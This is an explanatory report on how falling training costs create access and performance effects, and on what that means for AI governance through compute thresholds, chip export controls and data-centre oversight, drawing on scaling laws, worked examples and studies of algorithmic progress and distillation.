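# Access and performance effects of compute efficiency gains: what they mean for governing AI through compute

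## Training compute, its falling cost, and the controls built on it

The cost of training an AI model to a given standard falls every year, because improved chips provide more computation per dollar and improved training methods need less of it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, named two consequences. The access effect is that more actors can reach an existing level of performance, and the performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. Both matter for policy because governments use computing power to regulate AI. In the European Union, some legal duties start at a set amount of training computation, and the United States restricts who may buy or rent the most advanced chips.

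### Counting training compute

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model text as tokens (words or pieces of words), the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The unit of this arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP, which measures how much calculation went into a model, from FLOPS, or operations per second, which measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips can work.

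There are two common ways to estimate total training compute. One uses the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of analysing how models scale, uses a standard approximation in which the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to make a prediction for each token, and the correction afterwards takes twice that. Training compute is then about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

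The alternative starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they reach in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a project that continues the training of existing models, applies this method as the EU's rules set it out. A small trial used 8 chips with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for 900 seconds at 30% utilisation, which comes to 4.86 × 10^18 FLOP. The project's large model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 88,000 hours on a single Nvidia B200 chip. These totals are less certain than they look. If the developers had assumed 30% utilisation for every stage instead of using measured values, their figure for the large model would have been less than half as high.

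### Why more compute lowers prediction error

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. For a language model they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm of it, and average the result over a body of test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. As training compute grows, loss falls along a regular curve, the scaling law:

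L = A·C^(−α) + L0

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. L0 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The constant A sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and the exponent α sets how quickly the gap closes as C grows. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the values A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7 for language models whose developers divide their compute well between model size and data. Putting a few values of C into the formula gives:

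| Training compute (FLOP) | Error above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.42 | 2.12 |
| 10^23 | 0.29 | 1.99 |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 10^25 | 0.14 | 1.84 |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 1.80 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining error above the floor, so each successive increase yields a smaller absolute improvement. Halving that error takes almost 90 times the compute. Progress through spending alone is therefore expensive, which is part of why cheaper compute and better methods matter so much.

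The floor exists because even someone who knew the language perfectly could not guess the next word of every sentence. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpret L0 as the entropy of the data, or its built-in randomness, and the other term as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. They found the same kind of curve for text, images, video and mathematical problems.

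The fitted numbers should be treated with some caution. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the first systematic study of these curves for language, has an exponent of only about 0.054, and Henighan and colleagues list 0.048. Both fits leave out the floor, which researchers could not yet estimate for language, so their exponents are not directly comparable with 0.155. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating the law as a local empirical model because the slope differs between experimental settings. There is also no agreed explanation for the law. A popular suggestion, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines, is that the regularity comes from similar regularities in the training data, such as the way word frequencies fall off in ordinary text.

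### Performance and capability

Loss is a measure of performance, which Pilz and colleagues define as a hard metric such as prediction error on a test set. A capability is a kind of task the model can do in the world, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. Scaling laws predict performance, but lawmakers and policymakers are concerned with capabilities, which are only loosely related to performance. Although performance improves smoothly with compute, capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to forecast.

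Gundlach and colleagues partly connect loss to performance on tasks. They fitted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, against loss and found an S-shaped curve. As loss falls, scores rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. They also considered tasks that need several correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a five-step task about 33% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it about 59% of the time. A moderate gain on single steps can therefore look like a jump on the whole task. They speculate that most capabilities improve steadily as loss falls, but caution that loss may be a poor guide in competitive settings.

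Small differences in loss may matter even when the loss is near its floor. When Henighan and colleagues further trained image-generating models to classify images, classification kept improving with model size even after the image-generation loss had nearly stopped falling.

Training compute is also only one of the factors that determine what a finished system can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use extra compute while it works out an answer, but that more compute in initial training still helps.

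### Why the same performance gets cheaper

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues, who use this example, attribute such declines to improvements in hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and it rises as manufacturers fit more transistors on a chip and design chips specifically for AI. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given number of operations, and it rises when researchers find better model designs and training methods. Some advances involve both. For example, chips that calculate with shorter, less precise numbers run faster, but they only help if the training method tolerates the lost precision.

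Pilz and colleagues treat the two as successive conversions. Hardware price-performance turns an investment of *i* dollars into a budget of *b* operations, and algorithmic efficiency turns that budget into performance *p*:

b = f_h(i), p = f_a(b), and therefore p = f_a(f_h(i))

Compute efficiency here means how much performance a dollar spent on compute buys. It depends on how many operations a dollar buys and how much performance those operations produce, so gains in the two multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and a new method needs half as many to reach the same performance, that performance costs a quarter as much.

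Two trends reported in the same paper roughly account for the fall in ImageNet training costs. Hardware price-performance doubles about every two years, and the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halves every nine months. Over four years, the hardware trend makes training 4 times cheaper and the algorithmic trend about 40 times cheaper, for a combined reduction of about 160-fold. The observed fall from 2017 to 2021 was at least 200-fold, which is about as close as could be expected, since both rates are averages over longer periods. By this estimate, most of the saving came from algorithms.

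For language models, Gundlach and colleagues assume yearly gains of 1.4 times from hardware and 2.8 times from algorithms, or 3.9 times together. They multiply C in the scaling law by these gains, as if the developer had bought that much more compute. This assumes that an algorithmic improvement gives the same proportional gain in small and large training runs, which may not be true of every method.

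Compute efficiency does not account for all the costs of training an AI model. Pilz and colleagues assume in their analysis that developers have enough training data. They also point out that large training runs are difficult to engineer, so having the money for chips does not guarantee a good AI model.

### Three kinds of compute controls

Compute controls are rules that act on computing power, and they come in three main kinds.

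**Duties triggered by training compute.** Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting duty at 10^26 FLOP, but *Beyond Training* (2026) lists that order as revoked.

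**Limits on chip exports.** The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, though the details change with politics. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved applications to sell certain less powerful chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.

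**Oversight of large data centres and cloud customers.** A company that cannot import chips may be able to rent them in another country, and the November rule also addresses this. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Overseas data centres that serve such customers must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

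The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. That is roughly 330 of the B200 chips in the *Thomson* example. At that project's average utilisation, 330 chips would take about eight months to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

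### What the controls assume

All three kinds rest on two assumptions. The first is that dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, need a great deal of compute. Regulators cannot observe such a capability before a model exists, but they can count chips and operations, so they use compute as a proxy for capability and risk. The second is that few actors have that much compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for thresholds on the grounds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on everyone else stays low. These companies are the frontier developers, those whose models are among the most capable in existence at the time.

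Both assumptions have exceptions. Heim and Pilz note in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that specialised models of how viral proteins interact with their hosts could aid the development of bioweapons without needing much training compute. Thresholds also depend on developers reporting their compute honestly, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that regulators rely on developers' figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

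Rising efficiency weakens both assumptions. Cheaper hardware lowers the price of a training run without changing the number of operations, so more actors can afford a run of any given size. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, so a capability that once took more than 10^25 FLOP can later come from a run well below that threshold. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues assume, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 4.6 × 10^23 three years later, the amount that the *Thomson* developers used to train their large model. A government can move a threshold or rewrite an export rule, but each time it lowers the threshold, the rule covers more developers, most of them far from the frontier.

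## The access effect and the performance effect

A fall in training costs seems to help followers, the actors that reach a capability after a frontier developer has. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines the same intuition about training data. Large technology companies hold far more data than newcomers, so methods that learn from fewer examples should erode their advantage. The paper finds this only partly correct, because companies with a lot of data can use the same methods to build better systems. It calls the benefit to newcomers the access effect and the improvement in the companies' systems the performance effect.

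### From data to compute

Their model starts with a function f that gives a system's performance, f(d), after training on d examples. More data always raises performance, although beyond some point each additional example adds less. A more efficient method works as if it turned d examples into a larger number, g(d):

f_new(d) = f(g(d)), where g(d) > d

The performance effect occurs because g(d) is larger than d and more data always helps, so f(g(d)) is higher than f(d) and the same dataset gives better performance. If g also has no sudden jumps, some dataset smaller than d is now as useful as d examples used to be. The old level of performance then needs less data, which is the access effect. Suppose a method doubles the value of every example. A company with 1 million examples then performs as well as it would have with 2 million, and a newcomer with 500,000 performs as well as the company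 did before.

Tucker and colleagues also consider methods that add a fixed amount of data, for instance by first training a system on a related task. Adding the equivalent of 100,000 examples doubles a dataset of 100,000 but increases one of 100 million by only 0.1%. Both effects still occur for everyone, but an actor with little data gains proportionally far more.

Pilz and colleagues carried the distinction over to compute in their 2023 paper, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in April 2025. They write the whole conversion from dollars to performance as a single function, f_c:

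p = f_c(i), where f_c^(t+1)(i) > f_c^t(i)

The superscript marks the time period and is not an exponent. The inequality means that an investment of i dollars buys more performance in the next period than in this one.

### One gain read in two directions

On a graph of performance against spending, the curve rises from left to right, and an efficiency gain shifts it up and to the left. A given level of performance then requires less spending, which is the access effect, and a given level of spending yields higher performance, which is the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift, so any efficiency gain, whether from cheaper chips or better algorithms, produces both as long as the curve is still rising.

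Under the scaling law for language models, with the values that Gundlach and colleagues use, a training run of 10^24 FLOP reaches a loss of 1.90. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the same amount of compute reaches 1.84, which used to take 10^25 FLOP, and a developer content with 1.90 needs only 10^23. Any given loss now takes a tenth of the compute it did before. The improvement in loss for a fixed amount of compute is smaller for larger runs, because the curve of loss against compute flattens. It is about 0.13 for a run of 10^22 FLOP and 0.04 for one of 10^25.

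GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, is a well-documented case. The original run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips and cost about $43,000. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in about three hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips, for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A developer with the original $43,000 could now rent Karpathy's machine for about 1,800 hours, enough to train a much better model than GPT-2.

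A developer can use an efficiency gain to spend less or to build a better model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with models that came close to leading American ones at a lower reported training cost, and many commentators treated this as bad news for the companies with the most chips. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* with a made-up example in which a $10 million model solves 40% of some coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. An innovation that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. If each doubling of spending adds the same number of percentage points, a developer that still spends $10 million gets a model that solves about 46%. Amodei expects companies to put the whole gain into better models because greater intelligence is so valuable. He has an interest in that forecast, since he heads Anthropic,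 a competitor of DeepSeek, and advocates tighter limits on chip sales to China, but the arithmetic does not depend on the forecast.

In *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, Heim and Huang apply both terms to DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800 chips. Nvidia had designed these chips to stay within the American export limits of 2022. They argue that the efficiency that made this training possible will probably also let companies with larger clusters build more powerful systems. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes a similar argument about methods that let distant groups of chips train one model together. These methods may let more actors carry out advanced training, but the largest cloud companies can also adopt any that work better than their current ones.

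### Three actors and two capabilities

To show how a capability spreads, Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, invest significantly but do not try to lead. The third group, which includes individuals, academics and small collaborative projects, has very little compute. In their example, a model acquires "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level.

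The paper draws this with schematic curves and no figures, but a few invented numbers show how it works. Let performance be a score that rises by one point whenever effective spending grows tenfold:

score = log10(dollars spent × efficiency)

The large investor spends $1 billion on each training run, the secondary actor $10 million and the individual $10,000. Capability X requires a score of 10, and Capability Y requires 12. Efficiency starts at 1 and rises in steps to a million.

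| Efficiency | Large investor's score | Secondary actor's score | Individual's score | Cost of X | Cost of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 4 | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 1,000 | 12 | 10 | 7 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 13 | 10 | $10,000 | $1 million |

The falling costs in the two right-hand columns are the access effect, and the rising scores are the performance effect. At the start, nobody can train a model with X. After a tenfold efficiency gain, the large investor can. After a thousandfold gain, the secondary actor can too, but the large investor has reached Y. After a millionfold gain, the individual can train a model with X for $10,000, the secondary actor has Y, and the large investor is three points beyond Y.

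Actors always reach a given score in the same order, because efficiency multiplies every budget by the same factor and a larger effective budget always gives a higher score. Tucker and colleagues conclude that better data efficiency likewise does not change the ranking of actors if everyone has the same algorithms and keeps the same datasets. In a market where only being first counts, better data efficiency would then not affect who wins.

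The gaps do not change either. The large investor stays 2 points ahead of the secondary actor and 5 points ahead of the individual, even as X reaches everyone. Efficiency cancels out of the difference:

log10(10^9 × efficiency) − log10(10^7 × efficiency) = 2

The fixed order would hold for any curve that keeps rising, but the constant gaps depend on the choice of a logarithmic score.

A follower's wait also depends on relative budgets. The secondary actor has a hundredth of the large investor's money, so it reaches each capability once efficiency has risen a further hundredfold. That would take almost three and a half years at the 3.9-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume. The individual needs a further 100,000-fold gain.

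### What the model leaves out

Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions: every actor's budget stays constant, everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, and each actor can use only the models it trains. They relax all three later in the paper.

The example holds budgets constant, which leaves out the growth in spending at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and cite a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the large investor in the example raised its budget tenfold while the secondary actor's budget stayed the same, its lead would grow from 2 points to 3, with the extra point coming from higher spending rather than the performance effect.

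Developers do not have equal access to efficiency improvements, partly because they do not share everything they learn. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Some large companies, including Google and Amazon, also design their own chips, which their internal teams can probably use earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some methods help large runs more than small ones, so even a published method may not benefit everyone equally.

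The differences between developers can be very large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, came from training compute, release date and developer. By its estimate, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for compute and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of these numbers are uncertain because the compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates, but the spread is much too wide to fit the assumption that all developers move along one curve.

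**The analysis covers only self-trained models.** Many actors use capabilities that they could never afford to train. They can pay to use a model on its developer's servers, where the developer can still block misuse. They can also download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, run and modify. Once a developer has released the parameters, it cannot take them back. A well-organised group might also steal parameters that have not been released. If the large investor in the example published its model on first reaching X, the individual would have X immediately, while training it still cost $1 billion.

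A weaker developer can also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether this and other shortcuts could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. If a new technique helps both sides equally, the disadvantage remains tenfold. Copying a rival's ideas does not help followers much more than leaders, since leaders also read the literature and hire researchers from smaller companies. Distillation favors followers more, and Epoch AI estimates that it could shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several but not close it, though it describes the evidence as patchy. The gains vary greatly between benchmarks, and a model much smaller than its teacher loses some of its teacher's abilities.

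Growing budgets and secret methods mostly lengthen the lead of the largest investors, while released, stolen and distilled AI models give followers capabilities earlier than the simple version of the model predicts. The simple version is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a forecast.

### Thresholds and temporary monopolies

In the three-actor example, a model either has Capability X or lacks it. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance threshold, a point where a small increase in compute brings a large improvement in what the model can do. Thresholds favour whoever spends most. Between efficiency levels of 10 and 1,000, only the large investor has X. The secondary actor's score climbs from 8 to 10 over that range, but it cannot offer X until the end. How long the large investor's temporary monopoly lasts depends on its nearest rival. A competitor with $500 million would need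 only one further doubling of efficiency to end it. Heim and Pilz use "critical period" for the time before a dangerous capability spreads to people who might misuse it.

A system's usefulness can also have a threshold, even when its performance improves smoothly. Tucker and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which have no mass market until they are good enough. If an efficiency gain brings only a few companies to that level, the industry becomes more concentrated, even though every company's cars have improved.

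Pilz and colleagues caution that most ability thresholds are gradual, such as the improvement from garbled to coherent text. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same body of text and gave them 12 tests. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were academic exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. That value applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. An efficiency gain that lowers a developer's loss from 2.2 to 2.1 would therefore improve its exam results, but one that lowers it from 2.4 to 2.3 would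 not.

Sceptics reply that apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which counts an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure. Du and colleagues tested this on the exams using measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and still found the threshold.

Chance also played a part in more recent experiments, which complicates both positions. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models from different random starting points to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures, and the share of successes rose gradually with size. They saw something similar when they reset part of an existing language model 80 times and retrained it on news articles and exam questions. With 0.5 billion parameters,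 some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format and others failed almost completely, while copies with 1.5 billion learned it consistently.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when such abilities appear during training. The study used ten language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each with a different random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The ability appeared abruptly, when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the learned attention patterns into a snapshot of the model from just before the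 jump, the snapshot could do most of the task.

If this carries over to frontier models, the order of arrival in the three-actor example is only the most likely order. A lucky run could put a developer ahead of a rival with a slightly larger budget, though luck is unlikely to make up for a hundredfold difference in budget. The experiments use models thousands of times smaller than today's largest, since nobody can afford to repeat a frontier training run dozens of times to see how often it works.

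### Access, democratisation and the gap

People often describe falling training costs as the "democratisation" of AI. In a narrow sense the word means the access effect, as when Mertens and colleagues write that cheaper models help democratise existing capabilities. But it usually also suggests that more people gain control over the technology. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that unequal access to compute is a matter of governance as well as cost, because the organisations with the most compute set the agenda for what developers build and evaluate. In the last row of the table, the individual can train a model with X but has no say over what the large investor does with a model that scores 15.

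Equal access to a capability does not bring equal benefits either, because a company with more users, products and customers gets more out of the same model. Tucker and colleagues point out that a system that raises user engagement by 5% earns more for a company with a billion users than for one with a thousand.

The claim that "the gap is closing" compares leaders and followers at the same date, whereas the access effect compares the cost of a fixed capability at two dates. Data from Mertens and colleagues show that old capabilities can become much cheaper while the frontier moves far ahead. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest 15% on MMLU-Pro (after a correction for guessing) fell about 50-fold, and with small developers included it fell almost 8,000-fold. Part of that fall may reflect distillation, because a count of the small model's own training compute leaves out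 the compute that went into its teacher. Over roughly the same period, the best score rose from about 30% to 85%. Most of that rise came from a roughly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, which developers got partly by spending more and partly because each operation had become cheaper.

Whether the gap between a leader and a follower closes can also depend on how one measures it. Suppose the leader trains with 10^24 FLOP and the follower with 10^22. By the scaling law, their losses differ by about 0.2. If both become a hundred times as efficient, the difference in loss halves to about 0.1, even though the leader still uses a hundred times as much compute and the follower would still need a further hundredfold efficiency gain to catch up. The gap in capabilities could widen or narrow, depending on whether a threshold lies between the two models.

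## Which efficiency gains favour leaders and which favour followers

The three-actor example gives every actor the same efficiency gain, regardless of how much it spends. Real gains are less even. Some methods improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones, and others help only developers that have a stronger model to learn from. Companies also keep some of their best methods to themselves.

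### When the gain depends on scale

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats this factor as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needed C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs:

C_new = C / f(C)

The three-actor example assumes that f(C) is the same at every scale, which moves the whole performance curve left by the same distance on a logarithmic compute axis. If f(C) instead grows with C, the curve also tilts, and leaders benefit more from this scale-dependent gain.

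Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to match a model that took 10^20 FLOP with the old method, and that this gain grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in the old method's compute, reaching 20 at 10^24 FLOP. A follower still spending 10^20 FLOP now gets the performance that used to take about 2.5 × 10^20. A leader still spending 10^24 gets what used to take about 5.4 × 10^25. The leader still has 10,000 times the follower's compute, but matching both new models with the old method would take budgets more than 200,000 times apart.

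The tilt also reduces the compute needed for high performance by a larger factor than the compute needed for low performance. In this example, matching the old 10^24 run takes one-twentieth of the compute it did before, and matching the old 10^20 run takes half. A rival with almost as much money as the leader therefore benefits far more than an individual does.

If the leader used the method to reach a new capability, a follower that copies it still needs as much compute as the leader used to reach that capability, until someone finds a more efficient method.

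### How much past progress depended on scale

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to trace that figure to particular inventions. Its first experiments were ablations, in which researchers change or remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The experiments used a Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) with 3.6 million parameters, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

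Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. A newer activation function (the small calculation inside each artificial neuron) gave a gain of 1.17×, and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. Replacing an older optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) gave 1.67×. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate estimates implied that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. The paper attributes the gap to how well the parts of a system suit one another. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping out one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

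The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 20 or 30 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design. To reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, and setting the two curves equal shows how the gain grows:

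A_LSTM · C^(−0.067) = A_Transformer · (C / f(C))^(−0.093), so f(C) is proportional to C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore almost doubles the Transformer's advantage. By contrast, refinements to the Transformer since 2017 mostly improve efficiency by a similar factor at every scale, since a version with four components set back to older designs had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093.

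A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had advised developers to put most of any increase into a larger model, so that with ten times the compute they would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The two recipes perform about equally well at the scales the earlier study tested. The newer one does better in larger runs, so it helped developers with small budgets very little.

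Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model in 2023, gives an efficiency gain of 352× from the move to Transformers, 3.7× from the better division of compute and 2.6× from everything else, or about 3,360× in total. Because gains multiply, the paper compares their logarithms, and by that measure the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the total may be only about 20×, less than the 32× improvement that the paper attributes to a decade of better hardware. By this account, algorithmic progress has helped the largest developers far more than small ones.

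The weak point is the extrapolation. Epoch AI notes in a February 2026 review of the evidence that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so a conclusion about 2023 models reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Small errors in the exponents become large over that distance. When the researchers made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, their total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, though the two scale-dependent innovations still made up most of it. The comparison could also be unfair to LSTMs, because far fewer people have worked on tuning them for large runs.

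Later evidence mostly supports this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes a constant gain of 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, one that puts this gain at 7× for runs of 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20× for runs of 10^20 FLOP. These figures are hard to reconcile, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

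Forethought also suspects that reasoning training is scale-dependent. In this method, a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A weak model rarely succeeds, so it has little to learn from. No one has yet measured this scale dependence cleanly.

Other gains favour followers. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that removing poor text from the training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing, so followers get all the benefit of this method.

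Scale also affects who discovers new methods. A method whose gain grows with compute may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small experiment, so a lab that can only run small experiments may drop it. Conversely, many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (quoted by Epoch AI). Small labs are therefore badly placed to find methods that work at large scale, though they can read about them once someone publishes them.

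### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is the clearest example of a gain that favours followers. Instead of learning from the token that actually came next in a text, the weaker model (the student) learns to match the predictions of the stronger one (the teacher). A developer that can see all of the teacher's probabilities can train the student to minimise:

loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) · log p_student(token)

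The sum runs over every possible next token. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a good teacher gives "Canberra" a high probability, "Sydney" a low one and "banana" almost none. The student learns which wrong answers are close as well as which answer is correct, so it gets more information from each example than it would from ordinary text. A developer that pays to use someone else's model usually sees only the model's text, not these probabilities. The developer can still collect many answers, including the worked reasoning if the provider shows it, and train the student on them.

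DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That 3% covers only the student. A company that trained both models would use 103% of BERT's training compute, while a follower that used somebody else's BERT would use the 3% plus the compute needed to run the teacher. Most estimates of algorithmic progress likewise count only the student's compute.

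Distillation does much less to advance the frontier. If the best existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, a developer can use it as a teacher to match its capabilities with less compute, but distilling it with another 10^25 FLOP does not produce a better model. Leaders still use distillation to make small versions of their own models that are cheap to run. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, one of its leading reasoning models, from GPT-4.5, so the technique may have some relevance at the frontier.

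Distillation narrows the gap between small models and their larger teachers mainly when developers start using it, and afterwards both progress at roughly the same rate. But a student model of fixed size can still learn more from a better teacher. Each new frontier model therefore lowers the cost of capabilities somewhat below the frontier, and followers' progress comes to depend on how fast the leaders move.

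Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. A developer can have a strong model produce explanations and solved exercises, discard those that fail a check and train a smaller model on the rest. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example and thinks that better data, including synthetic data, accounts for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are not very different. Epoch AI is not sure that better data explains such fast progress either, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find it.

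Some better data favours leaders because it is expensive. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Followers cannot match that spending, but they can recover part of the data's value by training their own models on the outputs of the leaders' models.

Followers also benefit from knowing that something can be done. A leader spends compute on failed experiments as well as the successful one, while a follower can put its whole budget into an approach it knows will work, even if the leader published few details. OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning training was worth the effort, and DeepSeek came close to matching it within months, perhaps with some help from distillation. The usual estimates leave out this saving because they cover only the compute used in the final training run.

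### Estimates of yearly progress

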